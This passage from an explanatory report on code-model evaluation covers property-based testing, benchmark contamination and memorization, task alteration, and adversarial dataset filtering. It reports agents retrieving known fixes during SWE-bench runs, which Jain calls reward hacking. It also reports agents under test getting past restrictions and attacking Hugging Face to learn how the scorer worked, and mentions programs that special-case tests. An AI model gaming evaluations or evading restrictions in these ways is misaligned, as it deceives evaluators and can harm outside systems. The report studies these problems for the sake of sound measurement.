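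Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 83.4% of the bugs, followed by the newer Claude Opus 4.8 with 81.2%. Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, with 42.1%. In a sample of failures, 31% came from tests that discarded the inputs that trigger the bug, and another 31% came from generators whose range was too narrow to include those inputs. When the prompt asked only for a test that fails, without mentioning property-based testing, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after exposing one bug and found only 39.3% of the bugs.

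A tool that generates unusual inputs well may still miss wrong outputs. Naziri and colleagues compared their agent's tests with those from MetaMut, a tool that generates programs to test compilers. MetaMut reached more of the compilers' code and found 23 crashes, while the agent found four different ones. But MetaMut detects only crashes. Of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported from the agent's tests across all ten programs, 156 produced wrong results without a crash, an uncaught exception or a hang. They suggest combining the inputs from tools like MetaMut with properties written by language models.

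### How good are properties written by language models?

A property can be wrong, in which case it rejects correct programs, or too weak, in which case it accepts wrong ones.

Wrong properties are common. Maaz and colleagues ran an agent on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They excluded the fifth that a model had ranked lowest, reviewed a sample of 50 from the rest, and judged 56% to be valid. Naziri and colleagues sampled failures of the finished tests and found lower rates. For tests by the same agent running the newer Claude Opus 5, 9 of 30 failures were real, compared with 4 of 30 for Proptest-AI, a simpler system that never runs its own tests. These samples are too small to show that one system is better than the other, and the Maaz figure isn't directly comparable because it covers only failures that the agent reported.

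These are shares of failures, so they don't show what fraction of all the properties are wrong. They also come from mature software, where real bugs are rare. The same properties would produce more real failures on a weak policy's programs, so a smaller share of the failures would be false alarms.

Even a small share of wrong tests matters if a program has to pass all of them. If 1% of tests are wrong and a suite has 50 independent tests, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong. Sion and April saw something like this in their study of three software services. Between 0.7 and 2.3% of the tests from each set-up, which included property-based tests, wrongly failed the reference solution. Requiring a program to pass every test blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs under one set-up, and in none under another. (These counts leave out failures caused by a mistake in the researchers'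 own test runner.)

A developer who has a reference solution can discard any property it violates. When Sion and April counted only tests that their reference passed, just two blocks remained. Both came from tests that required the program to accept passwords made of characters the computer can't encode. The specification doesn't cover whether to accept such passwords, and the reference happened to accept them.

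This kind of screening can't detect weak properties, because a correct program satisfies them too. All four coin properties would pass it. To find weak properties, a tester needs wrong programs, which mutation testing can supply. Wahid, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts*, used mutation testing to score properties for a library of blockchain programs. The best model-written properties caught 26% of the mutants on average, compared with 32% for the library's human-written tests. For one program, both caught about 75%.

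Depending on the model and the prompt, between 10 and 25% of the properties also needed substantial repairs before they could run. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far behind current ones, so newer models may do better. But the low human score suggests that writing strong properties is hard for anyone.

### What happens on programs written by models?

In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared property-based tests with fixed tests. They started with the 21 HumanEval problems whose official solutions fail the larger EvalPlus test suite, and kept 16 in which the fault involved an edge case or slow code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test for each problem.

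The properties and the fixed tests each exposed 11 of the 16 faulty programs. Both caught nine of the same programs, and each caught two that the other missed, so together they caught 13. This suggests that the two methods complement each other, though only four programs support that. Tanaka and colleagues removed faulty tests before counting, so the result doesn't show how often correct programs would fail. The 16 programs are the benchmark's own solutions, although they present this as research on model-generated code.

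Property-Generated Solver, a system from 2025, checks model-written programs against properties. One model writes a program, another writes properties from the problem description, and the first model uses any failures to fix its code. Tanaka and colleagues cite a relative improvement of 23.1 to 37.3% in the rate of correct solutions over methods that use ordinary tests. For example, a success rate of 40% would rise to between 49 and 55%. This shows that properties can help a model improve its code, but it doesn't measure how many wrong programs the properties would reject after a fixed test suite had accepted them.

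Two other studies report how often tests reject model-written code, but neither tested properties. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for the requirements each submission might have missed, and rejected 34.4% of 4,487 submissions that benchmarks had accepted. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that tests written by language models caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the models received inputs that trigger the faults and a description of the intended behavior. Better input generation alone would not have been enough to catch those faults, because the tests still had to judge the outputs correctly. The researchers kept only the most challenging faults, so the rate for ordinary ones is probably higher.

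None of these studies reports how property-based tests perform on a set of programs that deliberately special-case their tests, and a search found no other experiment that does. The programs Gabor and colleagues collected would be a good starting point because some of them special-case the tests, but the researchers did not run property-based tests on them. Sion and April could not have measured this because their builder never produced a faulty program.

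## Can testing the code reveal that a solution was memorized or looked up?

Testing the code can't reveal that a correct solution was memorized or looked up. A recalled program can be identical to one the policy worked out, as in the coin task, so it passes every valid test and satisfies every true property. Reading the code may not help either, because people who solve a textbook problem independently often write much the same program.

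An invalid test, one that requires something the task description doesn't explicitly ask for, can sometimes reveal that a model recalled the solution. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task, which includes the parameter's name and a guess that Django added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. The task description alone gives little reason to mention that parameter. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

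If the tests are valid, a program's behaviour can't show whether the solution was memorized or looked up. To find out, a tester can choose tasks too new for the policy to have seen, change a familiar task and see whether the policy adapts, or control what the policy can access while it works.

### Have models seen the answers?

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contains benchmark tasks or their solutions. OpenAI looked for it by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task description, the original fix and the tests, along with 15 turns to get the other model to produce details that GPT-5 hadn't already revealed. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not leaked too much.

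All three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the text of the fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

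OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks the models remembered. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated this by hand in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Their reviewers showed a model the task's ID and a small part of its description, then revealed more in rounds. After each round, they checked whether the model had supplied correct details it hadn't yet been told. They found such details for more than 65% of the tasks with every model, and for more than 18% the model recalled part of the actual fix or the tests.

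The 18% is the safer figure because the 65% includes cases in which a model only named the right file or function, which models can sometimes guess. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on model-written code, cites a study in which models identified the faulty file from the bug report alone for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and up to 53% of tasks from other repositories.

Seeing a task in training can raise a model's score a lot. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) reanalysed two models trained identically, except that one also saw benchmark questions a known number of times. One exposure raised the score by about 1 percentage point, 16 exposures by about 21 points, and 256 by about 40 points. These were general questions rather than programming tasks, but the exposure was controlled, so it must have caused the gain.

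Even so, the share of tasks that a policy remembers is larger than the amount that memory adds to its score, because the policy could have solved some of those tasks anyway. Let s be the share of tasks that it can work out and m the share whose solutions it remembers. If the two are independent,

score = m + (1 − m)·s,

so memory adds m·(1 − s). A policy that can work out 40% of the tasks and remembers 30% scores 58%, which is 18 points too high. A policy that can work out 90% and remembers 30% scores 93%, only 3 points too high.

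### Tasks newer than the training data

A *date split* tests the policy only on tasks that appeared after its *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. In 2022, the AlphaCode team split CodeContests by date so that the test problems were newer than the training data. LiveCodeBench made the practice routine by recording every problem's release date, so testers can pick problems released after a given model's cutoff. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports results only on the 454 LiveCodeBench problems released between August 2024, when its models' training data ended, and May 2025.

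Tasks don't stay new for long, because newer models have later training cutoffs. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tests GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CodeContests problems that predate both models' cutoffs, and accepts that it is measuring recall and reasoning together. The benchmark in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) gains new problems daily, but the number of usable ones still depends on the model's cutoff. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, Anthropic's current models have a cutoff of June 2026, so only a few months of tasks remain usable.

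The cutoff can be uncertain. The same review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Nemotron 3 Ultra's initial training data ends in September 2025, but its later training data runs to May 2026. A tester who went by the earlier date would treat eight months of tasks as new when the model might have seen them.

Developers also look for contamination by comparing a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the older ones, they suspect it remembers them. But the later problems may simply be harder, and a model may legitimately know more about some periods than others. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models forecasting questions whose outcomes all came after the models' cutoffs, so none of the models could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the older questions in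 the set.

Zhang and Stadie deal with this by comparing the model with other models whose exposure to the problems does not change at that date. Suppose a model solves 50% of the problems from just before its cutoff and 35% of those from just after, while the comparison models solve 60% and 54%. The model's score drops by 15 points, but the comparison models' 6-point drop suggests that the later problems are harder. The change in difficulty doesn't explain the remaining 9 points.

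On LiveCodeBench, two older models showed drops of about this size. Relative to the comparison models, GPT-4o lost 9 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither had a statistically significant drop at any other date tested. The timing is good evidence of contamination, because a change in problem difficulty would not be expected to coincide with each model's own cutoff.

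The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive contest problems, reports no sudden drop for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, as the test is restricted to later and later years. But each average covers all the problems after the chosen year, which would smooth out a drop at a particular month. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and dates alone can't determine how much memory contributed, however many questions a tester uses.

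In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but they showed no clear decline on the reworded problems, even though no problem had been removed from the training data.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues then looked for an explanation in OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They chose 40 scientific papers from that data and used a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The method ranked the source paper first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions copied from the papers, but for only 17.5% of questions that a model had written about them. Rewriting therefore seems to weaken the link to the memorized text, and they warn that a benchmark with no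 decline can still be contaminated.

### Changing the task

A tester can also take a task that the policy may remember and alter it. The alteration has to make the remembered solution wrong, which is harder for programs than for single answers. If a policy remembers only that 30 takes two coins, a different amount will expose it. But a remembered program works for any amount:

| Change to the coin task | Example | Recalled dynamic-programming solution |
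|---|---|---|
| Different numbers | coins of 1, 7 and 10, amount 14 | still right |
| Different wording | fewest stamps that make up an exact postage | still right |
| Different rule | at most two coins of each value | wrong: answers 3 for 12 from 1, 3 and 4, when the answer is 4 |

The new task also mustn't be another familiar exercise. Asking for the number of ways to make the amount would change the rule, but many textbooks cover that problem too.

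Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, had GPT-5 alter 378 short Python tasks in MBPP+ and 1,140 harder ones in BigCodeBench. For each task, GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in the reference solution, then edited the description to match, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. They measured how far models' scores fell on the altered tasks, as a fraction of their scores on the originals. For comparison, they also had GPT-5 reword the original tasks without changing what the code had to do.

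| Tasks | Mean relative drop, reworded | Mean relative drop, rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0% | 12% |
| BigCodeBench | 5% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, solved about 42% of the original BigCodeBench tasks and about 26% of the altered ones. On MBPP+, the larger models' scores barely dropped. The study tested only models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 families, which are well behind current ones.

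Greater difficulty seems unlikely to explain the 46% drop on the altered tasks. Four experienced programmers compared every altered task with its original, without seeing how the models had done. They judged 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs to be about equally difficult, and the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier. Faulty tests could explain some of the drop, since the altered tasks needed new tests, while the reworded tasks kept the original ones.

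But even when difficulty doesn't explain a drop in score, memory of the particular task may not explain it either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues scored how closely each answer to an altered task resembled the original solution, from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 70B averaged only 0.24 on BigCodeBench, so it doesn't seem to have been reciting whole solutions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also multiplied similarity and drop to get a single index. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the solutions to some of the tasks raised this index from 0.07 to 0.18 on tasks left out of that training. The model had apparently become more reliant on familiar patterns in general. They state that the index does not show whether a task was in the training data.

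Chen and colleagues instead kept the tasks the same and changed the software around them. Starting from SWE-bench Verified, they consistently renamed files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered definitions, rewrote code near the bug and reworded the bug report. They kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the bug was still there.

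| Model | Original repositories | Altered repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of contamination. Changing the names alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6 to 7.4 points, more than any other single change. Rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2 points.

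To check whether the changes made the tasks harder, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the changes. This suggests that the changes didn't make the tasks harder, but a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

The experiment also can't separate memory of a fix from familiarity with the software. A programmer who had used Django for years would slow down too if somebody renamed everything in it. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the altered one, but submitted the same fix both times. The drop in score therefore probably overstates how many fixes the model had memorized. The altered score may better predict how an agent will do on a company's private code, where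 every name is new to it.

Similar doubts apply when models write tests rather than solutions. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small changes to programs and asked models to write tests for the new versions. Only 66% of the tests passed, and over 99% of those that failed would have passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on patterns from their training data. But in their main example, the changed program skips the last of its inputs, which looks like a bug. Someone who had never seen the original might also write a test for the behaviour that seemed intended.

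Edits that left a program's behaviour unchanged also lowered the pass rate, to 79%. Some of that drop would probably have happened without any edit, because the researchers had kept only programs that passed every test in a model's first set. The 13-point gap between 79% and 66% is therefore a better measure of the effect of changing behaviour than the full 34-point drop.

Not every study finds large effects. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) reports that altering tasks has a fairly small effect on most code models across most benchmarks. The effect was largest on MBPP, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues found only a modest drop on its extended version. The size of the drop evidently depends heavily on how researchers alter the tasks.

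### Keeping published fixes out of reach

An agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up while it works. Testing only on bugs fixed after the model's training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the fixes may already be published by the time the evaluation runs.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, compared agents in a standard test environment with the same agents in a strict one that aims to keep the known fixes out of reach. Jain works for Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent and also promotes its own private benchmark. Still, one of the worst results was for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5:

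| Model | SWE-bench Pro: standard | SWE-bench Pro: strict | SWE-bench Multilingual: standard | SWE-bench Multilingual: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark, so the newer model's improvement over it looks smaller in the strict environment. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 Max by about 15 points in the standard environment but only 6 in the strict one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 generally lost less than Opus 4.8 and Composer. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that telling the agent to keep working led to more attempts to retrieve the answer.

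A strict environment may also remove help that a programmer normally has, such as online documentation. If so, part of the drop comes from losing that help rather than from losing access to known fixes.

Jain also had a model read the records of Opus 4.8 Max's attempts at all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. It classified 63% of the successful attempts, about 400 tasks, as having obtained the known fix. Yet the strict environment lowered the score by only 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks. If the classifications are right, the agent could apparently have solved around three quarters of those 400 tasks without the known fix. So the share of successes that used a known fix greatly overstates how much the score would fall without one, just as the share of remembered tasks overstates the effect of memory.

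In a later post about SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Opus 4.8 Max's 73.0% in the strict environment suggests that lookups during the test don't account for most of that rise. But the strict environment doesn't stop the model from using fixes it remembers from training, so the 73.0% could still be too high.

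Agents can also get past restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Jain recommends reading the records of what agents did as well as restricting their access.

### When does it matter?

Recalled code is good enough for software that runs a shop till, and developers may even want to encourage reuse. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) reports that models solved more contest problems when the prompt included similar problems from a collection. If a test is meant to measure how well an agent works with all its usual tools, shutting off the internet would make the result less realistic.

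A memorized solution is a problem for users when their task only looks like the familiar one. If a till has only two coins of each value left, the textbook program for making change will sometimes return more coins of one value than the till holds. Ordinary tests of the coin limit will catch this error, and the user doesn't need to know whether memorization caused it.

Memorization matters more when people use a benchmark score to predict performance on new tasks. The policy that can work out 40% of tasks and remembers 30% scores 58% on the old benchmark, but would be expected to solve only 40% of equally hard new tasks. A developer who relied on the benchmark would choose it over a policy that scores 50% without any help from memory, even though the second policy should do better on new tasks.

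Recall is a problem for training rewards too. If all eight of a policy's attempts at a task recite the same correct program, they get the same reward, so under GRPO every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. If two attempts recite the program and the other six try to work out a solution but fail, training pushes the policy towards reciting.

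## Does removing items that shortcuts can solve leave items that need skill?

Adversarial filtering removes the items that a shortcut solves, as an alternative to writing better tests. In the coin task with coins of 1, 3 and 4, for example, discarding every amount that the greedy rule gets right would leave 24 of the amounts from 1 to 100.

Solving the remaining amounts doesn't necessarily take skill, though. On each of the 24, the greedy rule uses exactly one coin too many. A program that runs the greedy rule and subtracts 1 would get a perfect score, even though it is wrong on the 76 amounts the tester threw out.

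### Guessing the label from the wording

Adversarial filtering comes from research on language datasets whose answers a model could guess from the wording alone. A well-studied case is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

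The workers' habits revealed the labels. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. The contradicting hypothesis uses the word "not" to say that she is not taking money for the sticks. The neutral one adds a purpose, helping to provide for her family.

A classifier that never sees the premise can learn these habits. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of such classifiers on SNLI at about 67%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that they also do well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on model-written hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, so different models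 may share the same habits.

### Replacing wrong answers that are too easy

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering as a remedy for shortcuts. Its dataset has 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each gives a video caption and the start of the next one, and asks which of four endings completes it. The right ending is normally the real one, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

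The language model produced 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and the filter reduced them to nine. In each round, the researchers trained a classifier on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones. On the other 20%, they replaced two of the generated endings that the classifier easily identified with ones it scored as more likely to be real. The classifier combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed generated endings that were as good as the real one. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60% correctly.

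A new language model, BERT, soon scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% when given the four endings without the context, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. Guessing would give 25%. So the endings still contained plenty of clues to which one was real, but the four simple models had been too weak to detect them.

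Rerunning the filter with BERT as the classifier didn't help when the endings came from the old language model. BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because too few of those endings were hard for it to tell from real ones. With endings from GPT, a better language model, its accuracy dropped below 30%. A filter can only choose among the candidates it has, so it needs a good language model to write them as well as a good classifier.

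Zellers and colleagues used BERT and GPT to build a harder dataset, HellaSwag. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT scored 47.3%. They argue that benchmarks have to keep changing as models improve.

### AFLite, step by step

SWAG's method needs a supply of replacement answers. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a simpler method, AFLite, which removes whole items from an existing dataset:

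1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. The embeddings never change after this.
2. Train a linear classifier, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, to predict the labels of a random subset of the items.
3. Use the classifier to predict the labels of all the items outside the subset.
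4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many different random subsets.
5. Calculate each item's *predictability score*, which is the number of correct predictions of its label divided by the number of predictions. Only classifiers that did not train on the item count.
6. Remove the k items with the highest scores, but never an item whose score is below a threshold τ.
7. Go back to step 2 with the items that remain. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

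For SNLI, the embeddings came from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, after training on 10% of the data. Each round trained 64 classifiers on 50,000 items each and removed up to 10,000 items with scores of at least 0.75.

Here is a toy version with eight items. They all have the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage", and the embedding records only whether the hypothesis has a negative word in it. Each round uses eight classifiers that train on three items each, and removes up to four items with scores of at least 0.75. Suppose that every item gets five predictions in the first round, with these results:

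| Hypothesis | Label in the dataset | Correct predictions | Score | First round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is playing music. | contradiction | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | removed |
| The man is not holding anything. | contradiction | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | removed |
| A person is making music. | entailment | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | removed |
| A man is on a stage. | entailment | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | removed |
| There is no guitar. | contradiction | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | kept |
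| Someone is playing an instrument. | entailment | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | kept |
| The man is not asleep. | entailment | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | kept |
| A man has a guitar. | contradiction (a mistake) | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | kept |

Most of the hypotheses with a negative word are contradictions, so the classifiers learn to predict contradiction from that word. Among the four items that remain, one with a negative word is a contradiction and another is an entailment. In the second round, each classifier trains on three of these items and predicts the fourth. Every prediction is wrong because the only similar item in the training set has the opposite label. No score reaches 0.75, so the filter stops.

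The shortcut no longer works. But the last two items had the same score, even though "The man is not asleep" is a good test of the shortcut and "A man has a guitar" has the wrong label. The wrong label now affects one item in four instead of one in eight.

An item can score high without having a shortcut. RoBERTa's embedding of a sentence pair may reflect some real understanding of how the two sentences relate, in which case the filter would remove the item because the model can do the task.

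### What happened to the scores

Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data with a planted shortcut. The real task was to tell inner points from outer ones in a set of concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't do. They then added numbers that revealed the class of 75% of the points. On the version with the widest gap between the circles, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. A more flexible classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. So AFLite works as intended when the shortcut is easy to detect and the real task is harder to learn.

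The results on SNLI are harder to interpret:

| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Filtering shrank the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but the smaller size explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop, since the model scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 random items. Repeating the filtering over several rounds also mattered, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues instead removed the most predictable items in a single pass with one model.

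People's scores also fell, with the share of their answers that disagreed with the label rising from 11.9% to 22.2%. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may be removing items that are genuinely easy. Some of the surviving labels also look doubtful. In one pair, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the hypothesis describes a man giving a speech. The label is neutral, though many readers would choose entailment.

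Better evidence comes from test sets that AFLite did not filter. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on cues such as shared words. Le Bras and colleagues compared RoBERTa trained on the third of SNLI left after filtering with RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI. On the three kinds of HANS item, filtering raised accuracy from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on a random third of SNLI gave lower accuracy than training on all of it. The filter therefore seems to have removed items that led the model to rely on shortcuts.

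The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. After further training on each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models, the filtered model beat the model trained on all the data by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points. On some other tests it did slightly worse. In image recognition, training on a filtered 40% of the data gave 10.4% accuracy on a set of unusual images, slightly better than the 8.5% from a random 40% but well below the 20.6% from all the data.

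### Is the filter unfair to its own model?

A filter that uses RoBERTa's embeddings removes items that are easy for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa might do worse than equally good models on the remaining items. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this by filtering the evaluation sets of four language tasks with each of 18 models in turn, then scoring all 18 on what remained.

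Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used to filter the items, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

HellaSwag doesn't rule out the possibility that adversarial filtering handicaps the model used as the filter. The larger version of BERT did the filtering and still got the highest score, but it was also larger than GPT, its closest rival, and might have led by more under a neutral filter. The version of BERT that matches GPT in size scored 40.5%, slightly behind GPT's 41.7%.

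Phang and colleagues also found that the rankings changed from one filter to another, even when they excluded cases where a model was tested on items it had filtered itself. They suggest that some of this variation is noise. On MNLI, a more varied dataset of the same kind as SNLI, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model filtered the items, none scored above 45%. When 18 models are that close together and not far above chance, a few lucky answers can change the order. On two multiple-choice tasks where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones.

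They recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the model that did the filtering to measure how hard the filtered set is. They also suggest filtering with several different models, which would take more computation but might spread the handicap across them.

### Different errors and missing skills

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. One of their objections is that a model can do well on a filtered benchmark by making different errors from the filter's model, without making fewer. Suppose model A filters a test of 1,000 items, leaving the 100 that it gets wrong:

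| Model | Errors on all 1,000 items | Errors on the 100 that A fails | Score on all items | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the filter) | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 95% | 50% |

Models A and B each make 100 errors on the full test, but 90 of B's are on items that A got right, which the filter removed. Model C makes only 50 errors, but all of them are on items that A also failed, so C scores far below B on the filtered test. A developer who wanted a high score could aim for a model like B by avoiding the data that A trained on.

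Bowman and Dahl also point out that filtering removes skills from a test. If A can already handle negation, few items that need negation will survive, and a later model that can't handle it will lose almost no points. The program that subtracts 1 from the greedy answer benefits in the same way, because the filter has removed every amount on which the greedy rule is right.

They accept that filtering can remove trivial clues, but argue that the remaining items may still be a poor test of the task. The gains on HANS don't answer this, because they show only that filtered data can be better to train on. They prefer to measure progress with ordinary test sets that are better designed, more carefully labelled and large enough to detect small differences. A tester who still wants to filter could report scores on both the full and filtered sets, which would expose model B.

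### Mislabelled questions survive

A model that answers a question correctly is still marked wrong if the recorded answer is wrong. A filter that keeps questions models fail will therefore keep nearly all the mislabeled ones.

Let w be the share of questions with a wrong answer on file, and s the share of the other questions that the filter's model answers correctly. If the model never gives the wrong answer on file, the share of faulty questions after filtering is

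w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s)).

With 1,000 questions, w = 5% and s = 80%, the filter keeps all 50 faulty questions and 190 of the 950 good ones, so 21% of the remaining questions are faulty. A stronger model raises that share, to about half when s = 95%.

Phang and colleagues saw signs of this in SNLI and MNLI, where five people had labelled each evaluation item. Labellers agreed less often on the items that survived filtering, and agreement was lower when the filter used a stronger model. Some of these items may be difficult or ambiguous rather than mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for them and testing how well models predict the way people's answers divide, instead of scoring against a single label.

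Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Its creators tested proposed questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. People also checked the questions, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) lists more than 50 auditors from the data company Scale AI.

Errors still got through. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier audits that found ambiguous questions and wrong answers, and reports a larger one. Outside experts judged every question and answer, models attempted each question eight times to find disagreements with the recorded answer, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Two teams then independently proposed corrections for the faulty questions that seemed fixable.

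| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected, then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The share of wrong answers may be lower than 73%, because some corrections may concern only formatting or the explanation, and a question counts as uncertain if settling it needs expertise that the reviewers lacked. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions account for the whole overall gain, they make up between 18% and 33% of the benchmark.

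Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used model answers as one kind of evidence. If this biased any of the revised answers towards what models tend to say, the gains would be overstated. They say that the experts made the final decisions.

The filter may not cause all the errors. Questions at the edge of human knowledge are hard to write and check, so they would contain mistakes even without a filter. Comparing the error rates of rejected and accepted questions would separate the two causes.

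The same thing can happen with programming tasks. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, it found that most had tests that reject correct solutions.

### Filtering by named cues

AFLite removes items based on patterns in embeddings, which people can't read. Namjoo and colleagues tried a filter that uses six cues a person can check, including an answer's length, how many negative words it has and how much it hedges. They applied it to a 790-question version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, in which each question has one true and one false answer.

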